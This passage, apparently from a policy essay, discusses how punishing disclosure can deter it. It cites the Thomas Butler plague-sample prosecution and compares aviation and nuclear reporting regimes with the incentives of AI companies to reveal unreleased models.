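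Punishing people who disclose can discourage others from doing so. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Prosecutors accused him of lying about them. The jury acquitted him of that but convicted him of other offences, including improperly shipping plague samples to Tanzania, and he received a two-year prison sentence. In a later survey that Morse cites, many researchers feared that accidentally breaking the rules would damage their careers, although 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate such pathogens.

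Aviation shows that protecting pilots who report mistakes can bring in a great many reports, but those pilots lose little by reporting. A company that reveals an unreleased model may lose part of its lead, and immunity from fines would not make up for that. Confidentiality might, but the nuclear industry combined it with compulsory inspection almost from the start, so we cannot tell how candid operators would have been without government inspectors on site.
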